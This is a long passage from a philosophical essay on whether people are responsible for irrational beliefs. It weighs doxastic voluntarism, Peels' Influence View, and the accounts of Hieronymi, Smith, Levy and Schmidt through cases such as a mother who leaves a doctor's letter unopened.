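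Direct control over belief is more plausible when the evidence is unclear. Carl Ginet describes someone fifty miles into a road trip who decides to believe that they locked the front door. Alston would reply that either the evidence already seemed to favour the door being locked, or the driver merely decided to carry on as if it were. In Blake Roeber's subtler case, a person walking towards a blurred road sign should at first have no view about what it says, and from two feet away should believe that it says "Exit 15". Roeber thinks that at some point in between, the evidence supports believing and suspending judgement equally well, and the person can then choose either.

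Even if Roeber is right, this freedom does little to justify blame. When the evidence permits either attitude, neither choice is irrational, so there is nothing to blame the person for. The exception is someone who wrongly thinks the evidence leaves the matter open. Sam might make this mistake about Sally, and if believing that one has a choice is enough to have one, his choice could be irrational. But many motivated believers, including the shipowner, end up with no sense that the question is open.

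People have some non-basic immediate control over their beliefs, but it is limited. Richard Feldman observes that he can make himself believe his office lights are off by switching them off. This only works for facts that a person can change at will. In other cases the person can look for evidence, but what they come to believe depends on the evidence. For example, someone can open a book to find out the first word on page 3, but they cannot choose which word it is. Alston concludes that people sometimes control whether they form a view, but almost never gather evidence in order to form a particular one.

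People can attempt long-range control over their beliefs by reading only one side, seeking the company of believers and avoiding everyone else, or, in desperation, trying hypnosis. Pascal recommended attending mass and taking holy water to people who wanted to believe in God but could not. Alston thinks such projects fail too often to count as control. He is more optimistic about indirect influence, but does not think it can support the theory of justification he is attacking.

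These tests are stricter than blame requires. Alston asks whether people can acquire a belief they have chosen in advance. Blame for a belief would require only that the person could have avoided it. The shipowner could not have believed whatever he liked about his ship, but he could have kept his doubts by sending for a surveyor.

### Williams on believing at will

Alston relied on what people notice when they try to believe something. If that were all, the inability to believe at will might be a quirk of human psychology, like the inability to blush at will. Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that it is more than this, because beliefs aim at truth. The Harvard handout reconstructs the main part of his argument roughly as follows:

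1. If people could believe at will, they would be able to know that they could.
2. To know this, a person would have to be able to know, about some belief they still hold, that they acquired it at will.
3. Acquiring a belief at will means acquiring it whether or not it is true.
4. Nobody can regard something as their own belief while knowing that they hold it on a basis that has nothing to do with its truth.
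5. So nobody can believe at will.

The fourth step contains Williams's central idea. If a man knew that he believed his ship was sound only because he had told himself to believe it, he would no longer have any reason to think it was sound, and he would stop believing it.

The first two steps are easier to doubt. Barbara Winters objected that someone might be able to believe at will without realising it. Jonathan Bennett imagined a people, the Credamites, who can sometimes give themselves a belief at will when their evidence is inconclusive, and who immediately forget that they did so. The handout adds a comparison with forgetting. A person can know that they forget things, although they can never know, about a particular fact, that they have forgotten it and still do not remember it. (Forgetting isn't something people do on purpose, though, so it may be a poor model for a supposed power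 of the will.)

Nishi Shah criticised the idea that an activity with a built-in aim cannot be free. As Odoj reports the argument, lying requires aiming to deceive, but people still lie freely. The argument has some force, but a liar can choose whether to aim to deceive, whereas someone looking at rotten timber does not choose whether to care about the truth before forming a view.

Few philosophers accept Williams's argument as it stands, but many accept something close to its fourth step. Winters herself thought that nobody can believe something while also believing that their belief has no connection with its truth. Pamela Hieronymi gives a reason for thinking so. To believe that the ship is sound is to have settled the question of whether she is sound. The price of a refit bears on a different question, whether it would be pleasant or useful to believe it, so it cannot settle the first.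 (There may be freakish exceptions. Rik Peels imagines a perfectly reliable mind-reader, Dr Transparent, who pays $10 to anyone who comes to believe within a minute that they will receive $10. Here the belief makes itself true, and Peels thinks that a person could form it at will.)

This explains why the shipowner had to think about past storms and about Providence. His bank balance made him want to be convinced, but thinking about it could not have convinced him. A motive has to produce a belief through something that looks to the person like a reason. So Williams rules out being responsible for a motivated belief by simply choosing it, but not being responsible for searching for, attending to and interpreting evidence in ways that lead to it.

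### Belief as free as action

Matthias Steup and Sharon Ryan think that Alston's second premise depends on an unfair comparison. They draw on compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it. Many compatibilists hold that an action is free if it came about in the right way, for example through a process that responds to reasons. Steup argues that most beliefs meet the same conditions. A juror who weighs the evidence and concludes that the defendant is guilty has decided what to believe, in the same sense in which people decide what to do. Steup compares beliefs formed without deliberation to brushing one's teeth, which people do intentionally although they hardly think about it.

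Ryan replies to Alston's bribe example that people can be free without being able to do just anything. A driver sees a mother and child walking along the road, asks herself whether to run them over, and drives on. She could not bring herself to hit them even for a million dollars, yet nobody concludes that her driving is involuntary. Ryan's point is that our inability to believe for money that the sky is green likewise doesn't show that our beliefs are involuntary.

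A driver who decided to hit someone would turn the wheel, but a person who decided to believe that the sky is green would still not believe it. Odoj similarly objects that people can act against overwhelming reasons, however irrational that would be, but cannot consciously adopt a belief against the reasons they see. Steup would answer that this demands the wrong kind of responsiveness from belief, because actions respond to practical reasons, such as rewards, and beliefs respond to evidence. He calls it "chauvinism" to say that only the first kind of responsiveness makes for freedom.

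Peels, who agrees with Alston about direct control, has two objections to compatibilism about belief. The first is that responding to reasons does not make people responsible for their beliefs if they have no influence over them. Suppose someone is strapped to a chair in front of a screen. Their beliefs respond normally to what appears on it, but they cannot look away, ask a question, or make themselves go over the evidence again. If they jump to a hasty conclusion, Peels would say they are not responsible for it, because they could not have done anything about it. The second objection, as Schmidt reports, is that responding to reasons only makes a belief open to rational evaluation. We can say it is a good or bad response to the evidence without anyone being responsible for it.

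The example of the screen is less decisive than it seems. Someone who cannot go over the evidence again has lost part of the ordinary ability to respond to reasons, and Steup could say that this is why they are not responsible. But his view has a further difficulty with irrational beliefs in particular. If a belief is free because it responds to evidence, then the beliefs people most want to blame look the least free, since they responded to it badly. A compatibilist has to say that a general ability to respond is enough, even on an occasion when the person fails to use it. (Conor McHugh's account of attitudinal control develops the idea without treating beliefs as voluntary.)

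In "Doxastic Responsibility" (2007), Neil Levy examines replies that locate the necessary control in belief itself, as well as views that require no voluntary control, and rejects them all. He concludes that our lack of control over our beliefs typically excuses us from responsibility for them. If he is right, anyone who wants to blame Sam for his belief about Sally needs to find something else that Sam controlled.

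### Responsibility through influence

If people have any control over their beliefs, it most obviously lies in what they do before they form a belief and while they hold it. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century English Dominican, denied that anyone could accept a claim as true simply by willing it, but thought that people could influence their beliefs indirectly. John Locke argued that magistrates should not punish people for their religious beliefs, because nobody can change such beliefs on command. But he also held that people can control their attention, gather evidence and decide to reflect.

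Peels develops this into a full theory in *Responsible Belief* (2017). He agrees with Alston that people lack control over their beliefs, but argues that they can still be responsible for them, because they control other things that make a difference to what they believe. Peels (2018) calls this the Influence View. On this view, someone is to blame for a belief if three conditions hold:

1. There was something the person could have done such that, if they had done it, they would not have held the belief.
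2. By not doing it, they breached an intellectual obligation, which is an obligation to do things that influence one's beliefs.
3. They have no excuse for the breach.

Intellectual obligations may require someone to look for more evidence, ask other people, or take longer to think. They may also be long-term, such as an obligation to become less willing to believe gossip. Peels thinks that they can be moral, prudential or epistemic. According to the Harvard handout, it is quite controversial whether there are any purely epistemic obligations to act, and this affects whom the theory covers. The shipowner had an obvious moral obligation to investigate, but it is less obvious what obliges Carl, who harms no one by believing that the Earth is flat, to do so.

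In philosophy, tracing means explaining blame for a present state by an earlier blameworthy act or omission. Tracing needs some limit, because almost any act can affect what someone later believes. Suppose a man speeds, gets home ten minutes early, and hears a radio programme that gives him a false belief about vaccines. He would not have the belief if he had driven legally, but blaming him for it because he was speeding would be absurd. The usual remedy is to require that the person could have foreseen, at least roughly, that the act would affect their beliefs in this way.

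Anne Meylan also defends indirect responsibility, which she calls the consequential conception. On her account, people are responsible for their beliefs in the way they are responsible for the consequences of their actions. Someone who leaves a tap running is responsible for the flood, although the flood is not an action and they could not have produced it by willing it. Meylan prefers this to the view that being responsible for a belief consists in being answerable for it.

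### A letter from the doctor

Helen's six-year-old son has been tired and losing weight for two months. The doctor takes blood, and a week later a letter comes from the surgery, marked urgent. Helen puts it behind the clock and doesn't open it. She tells herself that children go through phases, and that the doctor would have telephoned if it were anything bad. Three weeks later she still hasn't opened it and still believes that her son is well. The letter says that he has a serious illness and asks her to bring him in immediately.

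Her belief is irrational even on the evidence she has, because a healthy child does not lose weight for two months and surgeries do not mark good news urgent. On an indirect theory, whether she is to blame for the belief depends on an earlier act or omission, in this case leaving the letter unopened. She had an obligation to open it, because her son's health is in her care and he cannot read the letter himself. (A neighbour who noticed the envelope would have no such obligation.) She could also foresee the effect on her belief, since she could realise without opening the letter that it might contain bad news, and that she could go on thinking he was well as long as she left it alone. If she had read it, she would have stopped thinking so.

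So Helen is to blame for not reading the letter, and because of that, for still believing that her son is well. She was not to blame before the letter came, since she had nothing to open. It also seems wrong to count the blame twice. She is to blame for more things than a mother who ignored the letter but guessed the truth, but she need not be a worse person or deserve more blame overall.

Peels recognises force, ignorance and luck as excuses, and small changes to the story show how each might apply. If an accident had put Helen in hospital on the day the letter arrived, she could not have opened it, and this would be a case of force. If the surgery had sent it to her old address, she would have been ignorant that there was anything to open. Peels holds that ignorance of an obligation fully excuses someone only if the ignorance is itself blameless, so it would matter whether she had neglected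 to give the surgery her new address. (This threatens a regress, because the earlier neglect may have come from ignorance too.)

Suppose instead that Helen had no worrying signs and no letter from the doctor, but failed to read a letter from her son's school about a museum trip. The teacher had scribbled on it that her son had fainted in class. Helen ought to have read the letter, and it would have changed her mind about his health, but she could not have expected that from a letter about a museum trip. She may be to blame for not reading it, but her belief that he is well is a matter of bad luck.

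Another version of the story raises a problem for the first of Peels's conditions. Everything is as it was at the start, except that the letter says the tests found nothing wrong. Helen is just as afraid of it and leaves it unopened for just as long, but reading it would have given her a good reason for her belief instead of ending it. If nothing else she could have done would have changed her mind, the condition is not met, and on Peels's account she is not to blame for the belief, although she has behaved exactly as before. Clifford would have disagreed, since he thought the shipowner would have been equally guilty if the ship had come home safely.

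One could reply that Helen is to blame for believing that he is well without a good reason, and that she could have avoided this by reading the letter. That seems right, but it changes what the blame is for. Peels has considered a related challenge, modelled on Harry Frankfurt's cases in which somebody seems responsible for an action although a hidden backup would have stopped them from doing otherwise. Suppose the original letter reports an illness, but Helen's husband has secretly replaced it with a forgery saying that all is well. She would then have kept the same belief whether or not she opened the envelope. Peels maintains, despite such cases, that responsible belief requires the ability to have believed otherwise, but many people would probably blame Helen without asking what was in the envelope.

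### Whether a belief is like a broken leg

A skier who ignores a sign closing a run, falls and breaks her leg is to blame for the injury, because it was a foreseeable result of her foolish choice. But nobody would call the broken leg irrational or tell her that she ought to stop having it. People do call Helen's belief irrational, and they would tell her that she ought not to hold it. That difference is hard to explain if her belief, like the broken leg, is only a foreseeable result of what she did, which was to leave a letter unopened.

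Alston notices that it is similarly odd to call a blood pressure rational. Some blood pressures are healthier than others, but calling one rational would wrongly suggest that a person could adopt it straight away as a means to health. But Alston also holds that people can't adopt beliefs straight away, and some beliefs clearly are irrational, so this lack of direct control can't fully explain why blood pressure is never irrational. Beliefs seem to differ from blood pressure in that people hold them on the basis of reasons, good or bad.

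Defenders of indirect control can accept all this. They can say that whether a belief is irrational depends on how it fits the evidence, and that whether the person is to blame for it depends on what they did. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee 1985) supports the first claim. Someone who walks into a lit room cannot help believing that the lights are on, and the belief is plainly justified. So a belief can be evaluated as justified or irrational even if it is not under voluntary control. Helen's belief is irrational, unlike the skier's leg, but she is to blame for it in the same way the skier is to blame for the leg, because of what she did.

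The answer is consistent, but it has the drawback of implying that nobody is ever responsible simply for being irrational. Schmidt explains that philosophers who hold this view must deny that rationality by itself requires anyone to believe anything. They can say only that people are sometimes required to make sure they are rational, when there are decisive moral or prudential reasons to do so. On this view, if a colleague says, "You've seen the figures, you ought to accept that sales are falling", the remark must be either an evaluation without blame or a disguised complaint about something the listener did or failed to do.

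Schmidt (2020), in *The Problem of Mental Responsibility*, tries to avoid the choice by distinguishing a sense of "responsible" in which people are responsible for their attitudes only indirectly, through what they do, from another in which they are responsible for them directly. Schmidt's later work adds that how much indirect control someone had affects how strong the blame should be, and sometimes what kind of blame is fitting. On this view, the unopened letter makes Helen's case worse, but her belief would be open to criticism even without it.

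### The careful believer

Martin's daughter has the same symptoms and he receives the same letter. He opens it at once. He calls the doctor, asks good questions, takes his daughter to a second specialist and reads everything he can find about the illness. He understands the evidence, all of which indicates that she has it. He still believes that she is well and that the tests must be wrong. He keeps every appointment, in case he is mistaken.

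Martin's belief is at least as irrational as Helen's, and probably more so, because he has better evidence. But he has done everything a conscientious inquirer would do, so if blame for a belief has to come from a failure to inquire, he is not blameworthy. It seems perverse that collecting a lot of evidence would free him from blame for ignoring it.

One reply is that people are obliged to do more than collect evidence. Perhaps Martin should have gone over the results with someone less involved, or asked himself why he accepts laboratory tests in every other case. Or the fault may lie further back, in years of dismissing whatever doctors told him. Some real cases will fit this description. But the further back one looks, the harder it is to claim that he could have foreseen the result. A young man who habitually laughs at doctors has no idea that twenty years later the habit will stop him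 from seeing that his daughter is ill. And we can always change the story so that Martin did consult a friend and question himself, with no effect.

Another reply is to accept that he is not to blame. If he did everything he could to get this right, his error is a misfortune, and those around him should feel sorry for him. This is humane, and it may be correct if grief or fear has left him unable to take in what he reads. It is less convincing if he could take it in. When his wife tells him to look at the results, she wants him to draw the conclusion they support, not to do more research. Drawing a conclusion is not one of the preparatory actions through which, according to Peels, he influences his beliefs. In a review of *Responsible Belief*, Björnsson likewise argues that the theory fails to account for one important kind of doxastic obligation and blame.

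### Self-deception and self-control

Odoj looks for control in how a person decides how much evidence is enough, a step that theories of inquiry tend to overlook. She describes four fathers who hear the same reports from several leading media outlets that chicken is dangerous for small children. All four generally trust such reports.

Christopher has no special stake in the matter and accepts the reports. Andrew has a severely autistic child who eats nothing but pasta with chicken, so he wants to check more serious sources before deciding. Thomas is a vegetarian who resents having to cook chicken for his child, and he accepts the reports at once. Gregory dislikes cooking, and chicken is the only quick dish he has mastered. He says the story is probably nonsense and that he will wait for serious scientific evidence.

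Christopher and Thomas set the same standard of evidence, and so do Andrew and Gregory. No rule fixes how much evidence is sufficient. Someone who wanted only to acquire true beliefs would accept too much, and someone who wanted only to avoid false ones would accept nothing, so everyone has to balance these aims. Odoj calls the way a person does this a doxastic strategy. She thinks practical concerns may properly affect it, as Andrew's do, provided the person still cares about finding the truth. Thomas and Gregory choose their standards because of what they would like to believe. Odoj calls this doxastic self-deception, a term she uses for any case in which someone's bias affects how they evaluate their evidence.

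Odoj argues that Gregory is free even though he deceives himself, because he could have noticed what he was doing. People have metacognitive abilities, which let them monitor and correct their own thinking. Gregory could have asked himself why he wants scientific studies about chicken when he never wants them about anything else, and then adjusted his standard. His freedom consists in being able to regulate how he forms beliefs, not in being able to pick the belief he prefers. Odoj thinks this satisfies the principle, which Steup and Ryan give up, that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Responsibility then varies with the ability to regulate beliefs, so young children and people with serious cognitive impairments have less responsibility or none, and adults differ in how much they have. Responsibility also extends beyond motivated beliefs to innocent mistakes,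 such as an error in a hasty calculation that the person could have caught.

This gives a better account of Martin than a theory based only on how much he inquired. He has set a standard that no evidence about his daughter could meet, and he does so only for this question. If he can notice and correct this, he is responsible for the belief. Odoj argues that indirect theories need something like her account in any case. More evidence is always possible, so a duty to inquire until one is certain would never end. She thinks that when a person may stop depends on whether they are honestly trying to find the truth, and this attitude is not a further act of inquiry.

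A person may find it much harder to tell whether he is like Andrew or Gregory than a reader of the two cases does. On the theory that Mele uses, people's standards of evidence depend on which mistake they are more anxious to avoid, which is why Andrew's standard is high. If Sam asked himself why he wanted so much evidence against his wife, Sally, he could truthfully answer that a false accusation might destroy his marriage. He might conclude that he was being as careful as Andrew, when he was really protecting a belief he could not bear to lose.

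The other difficulty is that a person can check their own thinking conscientiously and still get it wrong. Suppose Martin asks himself whether he is being fair to the doctors, thinks about it for an evening, and sincerely concludes that he is. He has now used his capacity for self-control as well as his capacity for inquiry. Odoj can say that Martin used his self-control badly and could have used it better. But his mistake was in judging the evidence about himself, and he didn't choose that judgement any more than he chose his belief about his daughter.

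## Blame for the belief itself

Martin did not choose to believe that his daughter was well, or to think he was being fair to her doctors. If blame always requires a choice, we have to keep looking further back for one, and there may not be one to find. Some philosophers think the search is a mistake. They argue that people can be to blame for things they do not voluntarily control, including a belief itself, whatever they did or failed to do beforehand.

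Martin's wishful belief can be compared with a prejudiced one. Walter, a retired surgeon, believes that women lack the nerve for surgery. He picked this up from his teachers as a student and never decided whether to accept it. He worked with many excellent women surgeons, but he thinks of each as an exception. He was always polite to them, and he no longer has any say in hiring.

### Evil beliefs

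Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, begins with anger. In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus warns that anyone who is angry with his brother without cause is liable to judgement. Adams thinks that ordinary morality agrees, although people do not get angry voluntarily, and he takes the same view of some beliefs. His best-known example is a graduate of the Hitler Youth, who holds Nazi convictions because of his education. The argument runs roughly as follows:

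1. Some beliefs are morally bad to hold, whatever the person goes on to do.
2. People's beliefs are part of who they are morally, however they came by them.
3. People are open to reproach for what they are morally.
4. So the graduate is open to reproach for his convictions, even if he never chose them.

Someone might accept the first two steps and still think the graduate is a bad man without being to blame for it. Levy (2005) takes this position in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* and quotes Adams's answer. Adams finds it strange to say that one thinks poorly of a man, believing his motives thoroughly selfish, but does not blame him. For Adams, thinking poorly of someone in this way is already "a form of unspoken blame".

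The argument applies to Walter, whose belief belittles half of humanity, but not to Martin, because there is nothing evil about believing that one's child is well. The graduate's convictions are reprehensible because of their content, and they would be no better if he had misleading evidence for them. In *The virtue of faith*, Adams (1984) argues that in many cases we should praise beliefs for being right rather than for being rational. So Adams gives us a reason to blame people for some beliefs they did not choose, but not for being irrational.

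### Belief as an answer to a question

Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, offers an argument that covers beliefs in general:

1. To believe something is to have settled for oneself the question whether it is true.
2. If someone has settled a question, others can properly ask for the reasons, if any, for which they settled it as they did.
3. A person's answers to such questions make up their view of what is true and what matters.
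4. This view is what others assess when they praise or blame the person.
5. So people are responsible for their beliefs, whether or not they hold them voluntarily.

Hieronymi uses "settling" a question to mean only having an answer to it. Anyone who believes that it will rain has answered yes to the question of whether it will, even without deliberating or thinking about it. The second step also holds when someone has no reasons at all. A woman with empty pockets can answer "none" when asked how much money is in them, and only someone without pockets can reject the question. Similarly, a person who believes something for no reason still has to answer for the belief, but has a poor answer.

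If this is right, we need to explain why so many people think responsibility requires voluntary control. Hieronymi answers that it often does, for things outside the mind. We learn little about a man from a mess in the kitchen unless he made it on purpose, foresaw it, or neglected a duty to clean it up. Voluntary control connects the mess to his mind, but a belief needs no such connection because it is already part of his mind. This also explains what is wrong with comparing an irrational belief to a broken leg, which is not part of the mind.

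Hieronymi adds that intentions are no more voluntary than beliefs. On her account, an activity is voluntary if a person can do it for any reason they think makes it worth doing. People can rearrange the furniture to save space, to annoy a spouse or as a joke, but they cannot believe something as a joke. Nor can they form an intention just because it would be good to have one. In Gregory Kavka's puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a fortune if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day, and if they form the intention they will get the money whether or not they drink it. Since they know they will have no reason to drink it when the time comes, they seem unable to form the intention. If a lack of voluntary control excused beliefs, it would apparently excuse intentions too, and hardly anyone would excuse a would-be murderer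 for intending to kill.

The comparison is useful but imperfect. A bribe could persuade the would-be murderer to give up his plan, because money can be a reason not to kill someone, but it could not persuade Martin that his daughter is ill. Hieronymi accepts this difference. She explains that almost anything can bear on the question of whether to do something, whereas only evidence bears on the question of whether a child is ill. She thinks people still actively control their beliefs, by thinking about the world and coming to conclusions about it.

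Suppose Martin's wife asks him why he thinks their daughter is well. He says that laboratories mix up samples, and that the girl was running around the garden yesterday. Those are poor reasons, but they answer her question, and she can fairly criticise them. Someone can likewise challenge Walter to defend his view, and he might mention two women who dropped out of training in 1985.

The two men are equally answerable, but their beliefs reveal different things about them. Walter's belief shows how little credit he gives his female colleagues, who could reasonably resent it, while Martin's mostly shows how frightened he is. Hieronymi allows for this difference because she thinks people can be responsible by epistemic standards as well as moral ones, and that failing to meet each kind calls for a different reaction. Martin could therefore deserve criticism for his thinking but very little moral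 blame.

Martin's case also raises a difficulty for the third step. The reasons he gives may have little to do with why he believes that his daughter is well. If his wife refuted them, he might find others out of fear. Hieronymi can reply that Martin still takes his daughter to be well, so this is part of his view of the world, however he came to hold it. That seems right, but we may learn less from that view about his judgement than about what he cannot face.

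### Criticism as a demand for reasons

Smith (2008), in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, starts from the nature of criticism. Smith once failed a hearing test at school. It was mortifying, but it gave nobody grounds to reproach her. Calling someone selfish is different, because it challenges them to justify themselves or admit that they were wrong. The argument can be put in four steps:

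1. To criticise someone morally is, in part, to demand that they justify something, and reconsider it if they can't.
2. It makes sense to demand this of anything that reflects the person's own judgements about reasons.
3. Beliefs normally reflect such judgements, even hasty or incomplete ones, whether or not the person chose them.
4. So people are normally responsible for their beliefs, and open to criticism if they have judged badly.

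As evidence, Smith notes that people often make such demands in everyday life. They ask each other "What in the world do you find funny about that?" without supposing that anyone chose to be amused. In E. M. Forster's *Howards End*, Margaret has forgiven her husband Henry for having a mistress, but he drives her sister from the house for having a lover. Margaret is furious that he cannot see the connection. Smith reads her as blaming him for a failure of judgement rather than a bad choice.

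R. Jay Wallace objects that criticising a philosopher's opinions about causation is very different from blaming him for supporting racist hiring. Only the second carries real opprobrium, he argues, so blame must involve more than a demand for reasons. Smith replies that the difference lies in the subject matter. Criticism of the philosopher's belief that black people and women were inferior, if he held it, would carry just as much opprobrium, while criticism of an action such as supporting research into supernatural causation would carry none. She therefore distinguishes the depth of a criticism, which depends on whether it makes sense to demand reasons, from its significance, which depends on what standard the person has failed to meet.

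By this test, criticism of Martin is as deep as criticism of Walter. But Walter's belief is morally significant because it concerns how he regards other people, whereas Martin's is an error about a blood test. If this is right, Martin is fully responsible for his belief, but most of the usual moral reactions to it would be out of place.

Smith accepts that some thoughts do not reflect a person's judgement. Suppose a hypnotist makes a man think "Jones is evil" whenever the phone rings, although Jones is his best friend and the thought puzzles him each time. Asking the man to defend the thought would be pointless. Martin, by contrast, argues for his belief and relies on it when he tells his relatives not to worry, which makes it much harder to treat as foreign to him.

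### Bad without being blameworthy

Critics of Hieronymi and Smith can argue that irrational belief often opens a person to evaluation, but that blame requires something more. A weak chess player, for example, moves her knight to the edge of the board and loses a rook. She had settled the question of where to move, and she had reasons, which her opponent can ask about. We can call the move bad and her a poor player, but if she was concentrating and could not see the danger, most people would not blame her. Peels, as we saw, makes this objection to the idea that responding to reasons is enough for responsibility.

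Levy has a broader version of the objection. Even his opponents recognise bad attitudes for which nobody is to blame, such as those produced by a brief mental illness, so they need to show why the distinction between bad and blameworthy attitudes disappears in other cases. Levy thinks it is not enough that beliefs are in principle sensitive to judgement. If intelligent beings on most planets could change their height by changing their judgements, and humans were a rare exception, height would be the kind of thing that is sensitive to judgement, but humans still would not be responsible for theirs. Similarly, if Walter cannot revise his opinion of women, it seems irrelevant that other people can revise theirs.

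The comparison with height leaves out part of Smith's view. Unlike a person's height, Walter's belief is an opinion, even if he cannot change it. But the example shows that his opponents need to say whether they rely on what a belief expresses or on what the person can do about it.

Levy also offers a forward-looking explanation of why people ask each other to justify their attitudes. When a colleague challenges Walter, she draws his attention to a flaw he may not have noticed, which can help bring his belief under his control. He may be responsible for it from then on, but it does not follow that he was responsible before. Levy adds that someone with a racist upbringing may need to hear why racism is false, as well as have their racism pointed out.

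This is a good defence of someone who has never encountered the evidence, but a weaker defence of people who resist it. Walter spent decades watching women operate. Martin has read every report and heard his wife's objections. If a challenge can make someone responsible by showing them what is wrong with their belief, both men have already faced something close to such a challenge. Levy could still say that they lacked control over how they responded.

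It is also doubtful that all such demands are forward-looking. Suppose a woman finds out that a close friend once suspected her of stealing from him, only because she was short of money. He has long since dropped the suspicion, so she has nothing left to correct, but she may still ask how he could have thought it and expect him to apologise. Levy points out that people can apologise without admitting responsibility, as when a passenger who steps on someone's foot in a crowded subway says "sorry" to make clear that he meant no harm. But the friend has no excuse quite like "I lost my balance". He did think badly of her, and an apology that only reassured her about his present opinion would probably seem evasive.

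Smith replies to Levy that if we call an ordinary adult's judgements bad but do not hold the adult responsible for them, we treat that person as somebody to manage or train rather than reason with. We do take this attitude towards vicious dogs and bratty toddlers, because they do not act on judgements they could defend. Smith thinks treating an adult this way is disrespectful, and that it is better to be blamed for one's faults than pitied for them.

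Smith also separates responsibility for a judgement from responsibility for having become the sort of person who makes it. Robert Harris, who suffered terrible abuse as a child, murdered two young men. He may not have been responsible for becoming cruel, but on her view he was fully responsible for his judgement that other people's lives did not matter. A brutal upbringing makes some reasons harder to appreciate, which can make the criticism less serious but does not reduce the responsibility. People can also be responsible without being blameworthy. Levy suggests that, if we discovered that plants can suffer, Smith's approach would imply that people who now tread on them are blameworthy. Smith replies that they are not, because reasonable people have no reason to think that plants feel pain.

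The appeal to respect is less convincing than the rest of Smith's reply. Walter's colleague can argue with him as an equal without blaming him for what he thought before the argument. Treating someone as unable to reason is disrespectful if they can, but whether Walter can reason about women is part of the dispute. Smith's better point is that a bad judgement, unlike poor hearing, is more than an unwelcome fact about a person. The chess player's mistake reflects her judgement too, so Smith could say that the player is responsible for it but that it doesn't much matter. Levy would say that this uses "responsible" so broadly that the word no longer has much to do with blame.

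### Vices nobody chose

Some philosophers consider the character a belief comes from as well as the belief itself. In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), Quassim Cassam discusses intellectual vices such as arrogance, closed-mindedness and imperviousness to evidence. He defines them as blameworthy or otherwise reprehensible traits, attitudes or ways of thinking that systematically get in the way of gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. Walter's habit of treating every good woman surgeon as an exception is a plausible example.

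Cassam distinguishes responsibility for acquiring a vice from responsibility for failing to revise it. People are usually not responsible for acquiring their vices, because much of their character forms in childhood. But an adult who could become more open-minded but does not may be responsible for remaining closed-minded. People who have been indoctrinated or abused, however, may be unable to change, and Cassam thinks we hesitate to blame them because they lack control. We can still criticise them, since the vice reflects badly on them.

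So for Cassam, Walter is to blame for not learning to take his colleagues' successes at face value if he could have learned to. If his training left him unable to, he is open to criticism but not blame. This is close to Levy's distinction between the bad and the blameworthy, although Cassam gives more importance to criticism without blame.

Tanesini (2020), in *Blaming the intellectually vicious*, raises a problem for this account that Heather Battaly had formulated. Battaly's general worry is that it is hard to say which unchosen qualities count against a person. If we require control, we have to excuse many biases and much of the closed-mindedness that people absorb from their surroundings, though these are among the clearest examples of intellectual vice. Without that requirement, we need some other reason not to count a failing memory against someone, since it is also unchosen and also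 impedes knowledge.

Smith's account suggests one way to separate blameworthy failings from blameless ones, because closed-mindedness reflects a judgement about whose objections are worth hearing and a failing memory does not. Bias is harder to classify. A man who sincerely believes that women make excellent surgeons may still feel uneasy when one is about to operate on him, and it is unclear whether his unease reflects his judgement or conflicts with it.

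Luvisotto (2021) accepts that control is unnecessary and bases responsibility on a person's evaluative orientation, meaning their sensitivity to practical and theoretical reasons as shaped by their values. People are open to criticism for beliefs that express a vice, and for some that express a value that is neither a virtue nor a vice. This account fits Walter well, but its implications for Martin are less clear. He is conscientious about everything else and may be irrational only this once, and his belief, if it expresses anything about his values, mostly expresses love for his daughter.

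### Careful people with false beliefs

Buckley argues that people can hold someone responsible for a belief that reveals nothing bad about him. He uses the example of Diligent Doug, who lives in a community whose leaders have cut off outside evidence about climate change. Doug cares about the truth and often goes to the library to read about it, but the evidence available to him leads him to believe that humans are not changing the climate. His belief shows nothing wrong with him as a believer. Buckley contrasts him with a man whose belief shows him to be dogmatic, because he has plenty of good evidence and does not consider it carefully.

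Buckley does not think Doug is to blame. But others can reasonably stop taking his word about the climate, and Buckley regards this as a way of holding him responsible. People care whether others treat them as reliable sources, so the loss of trust is more than a private negative judgment. Buckley compares it with a legal example from Antti Kauppinen. A driver feels sober, and a reliable friend has assured him that his drinks were very weak, but he turns out to be over the limit. He may not deserve resentment, but he should still pay the fine.

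One objection is that people would be treating Doug like a broken thermometer, which they stop relying on but don't hold responsible. Buckley replies that this attitude suits someone who is talking in their sleep or has a paranoid delusion, whereas Doug is fully rational and his belief is his own. This doesn't quite answer the objection. If a careful friend has been given last year's railway timetable, we will stop asking her about trains, but it would be odd to say we are holding her responsible.

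Doug's belief also fits his evidence, so it is not irrational, and the case does not show that irrational believers are to blame even if Buckley is right about him. It does show that reduced trust is poor evidence of blame. For example, Martin's relatives may stop asking him how his daughter is and ask his wife instead, but they might do the same if he were only misinformed.

### Combining direct blame with indirect control

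Views based on indirect control have difficulty accounting for Martin, who inquired as well as anyone could, while those based on judgement alone don't easily explain why Helen's unopened letter makes her case worse. Schmidt defends a hybrid of the two in *Responsibility for Rationality*. On this view, people are directly responsible for irrational beliefs because beliefs respond to reasons. They are also responsible for how they manage their minds, so indirect control still affects how much blame is appropriate and what kind.

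One of Schmidt's arguments for direct responsibility concerns people who have an excellent reason to make themselves worse thinkers. Suppose a kidnapper will free a hostage only if a man spends a year training himself to be dogmatic. The man does so, and he is not to blame for it. The following year, his dogmatism leads him to dismiss good evidence against one of his beliefs. Schmidt holds that having a good reason to cultivate an intellectual vice does not excuse having the vice. If the man is to blame for dismissing the evidence, the blame cannot come from his decision to become dogmatic, because that decision was right.

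This man's friends might well feel sorry for him, and the hostage would have good reason to be grateful. They might all stop trusting his judgement, but Doug's case suggests that this would not be blame. The argument needs a reaction that goes beyond mistrust and still seems fitting for someone who did nothing wrong in becoming dogmatic.

The hybrid view does give plausible results in the earlier cases. Helen and Martin both believe against their evidence, so both are directly responsible. Helen could also have corrected her belief in a minute by opening an envelope, and her son might one day resent that she didn't. Martin had no such easy remedy, so any blame should be milder, perhaps closer to his wife's exasperation than to resentment. Walter falls in between. Nobody sent him an urgent letter, but he had thirty years to ask himself why there were so many exceptions. A surgeon who had only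 worked with men would have had less opportunity to find out he was wrong.

A defender of indirect control could accept all these comparisons and explain them entirely by people's opportunities to inquire. Deciding between the two views requires a case in which someone had no such opportunity. If Martin did everything that could have changed his mind, Peels would say that no blame remains, while Schmidt can say that some does. Schmidt's answer is more convincing if Martin could have taken in the test results than if fear prevented him from doing so.

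## The capacity to respond to evidence

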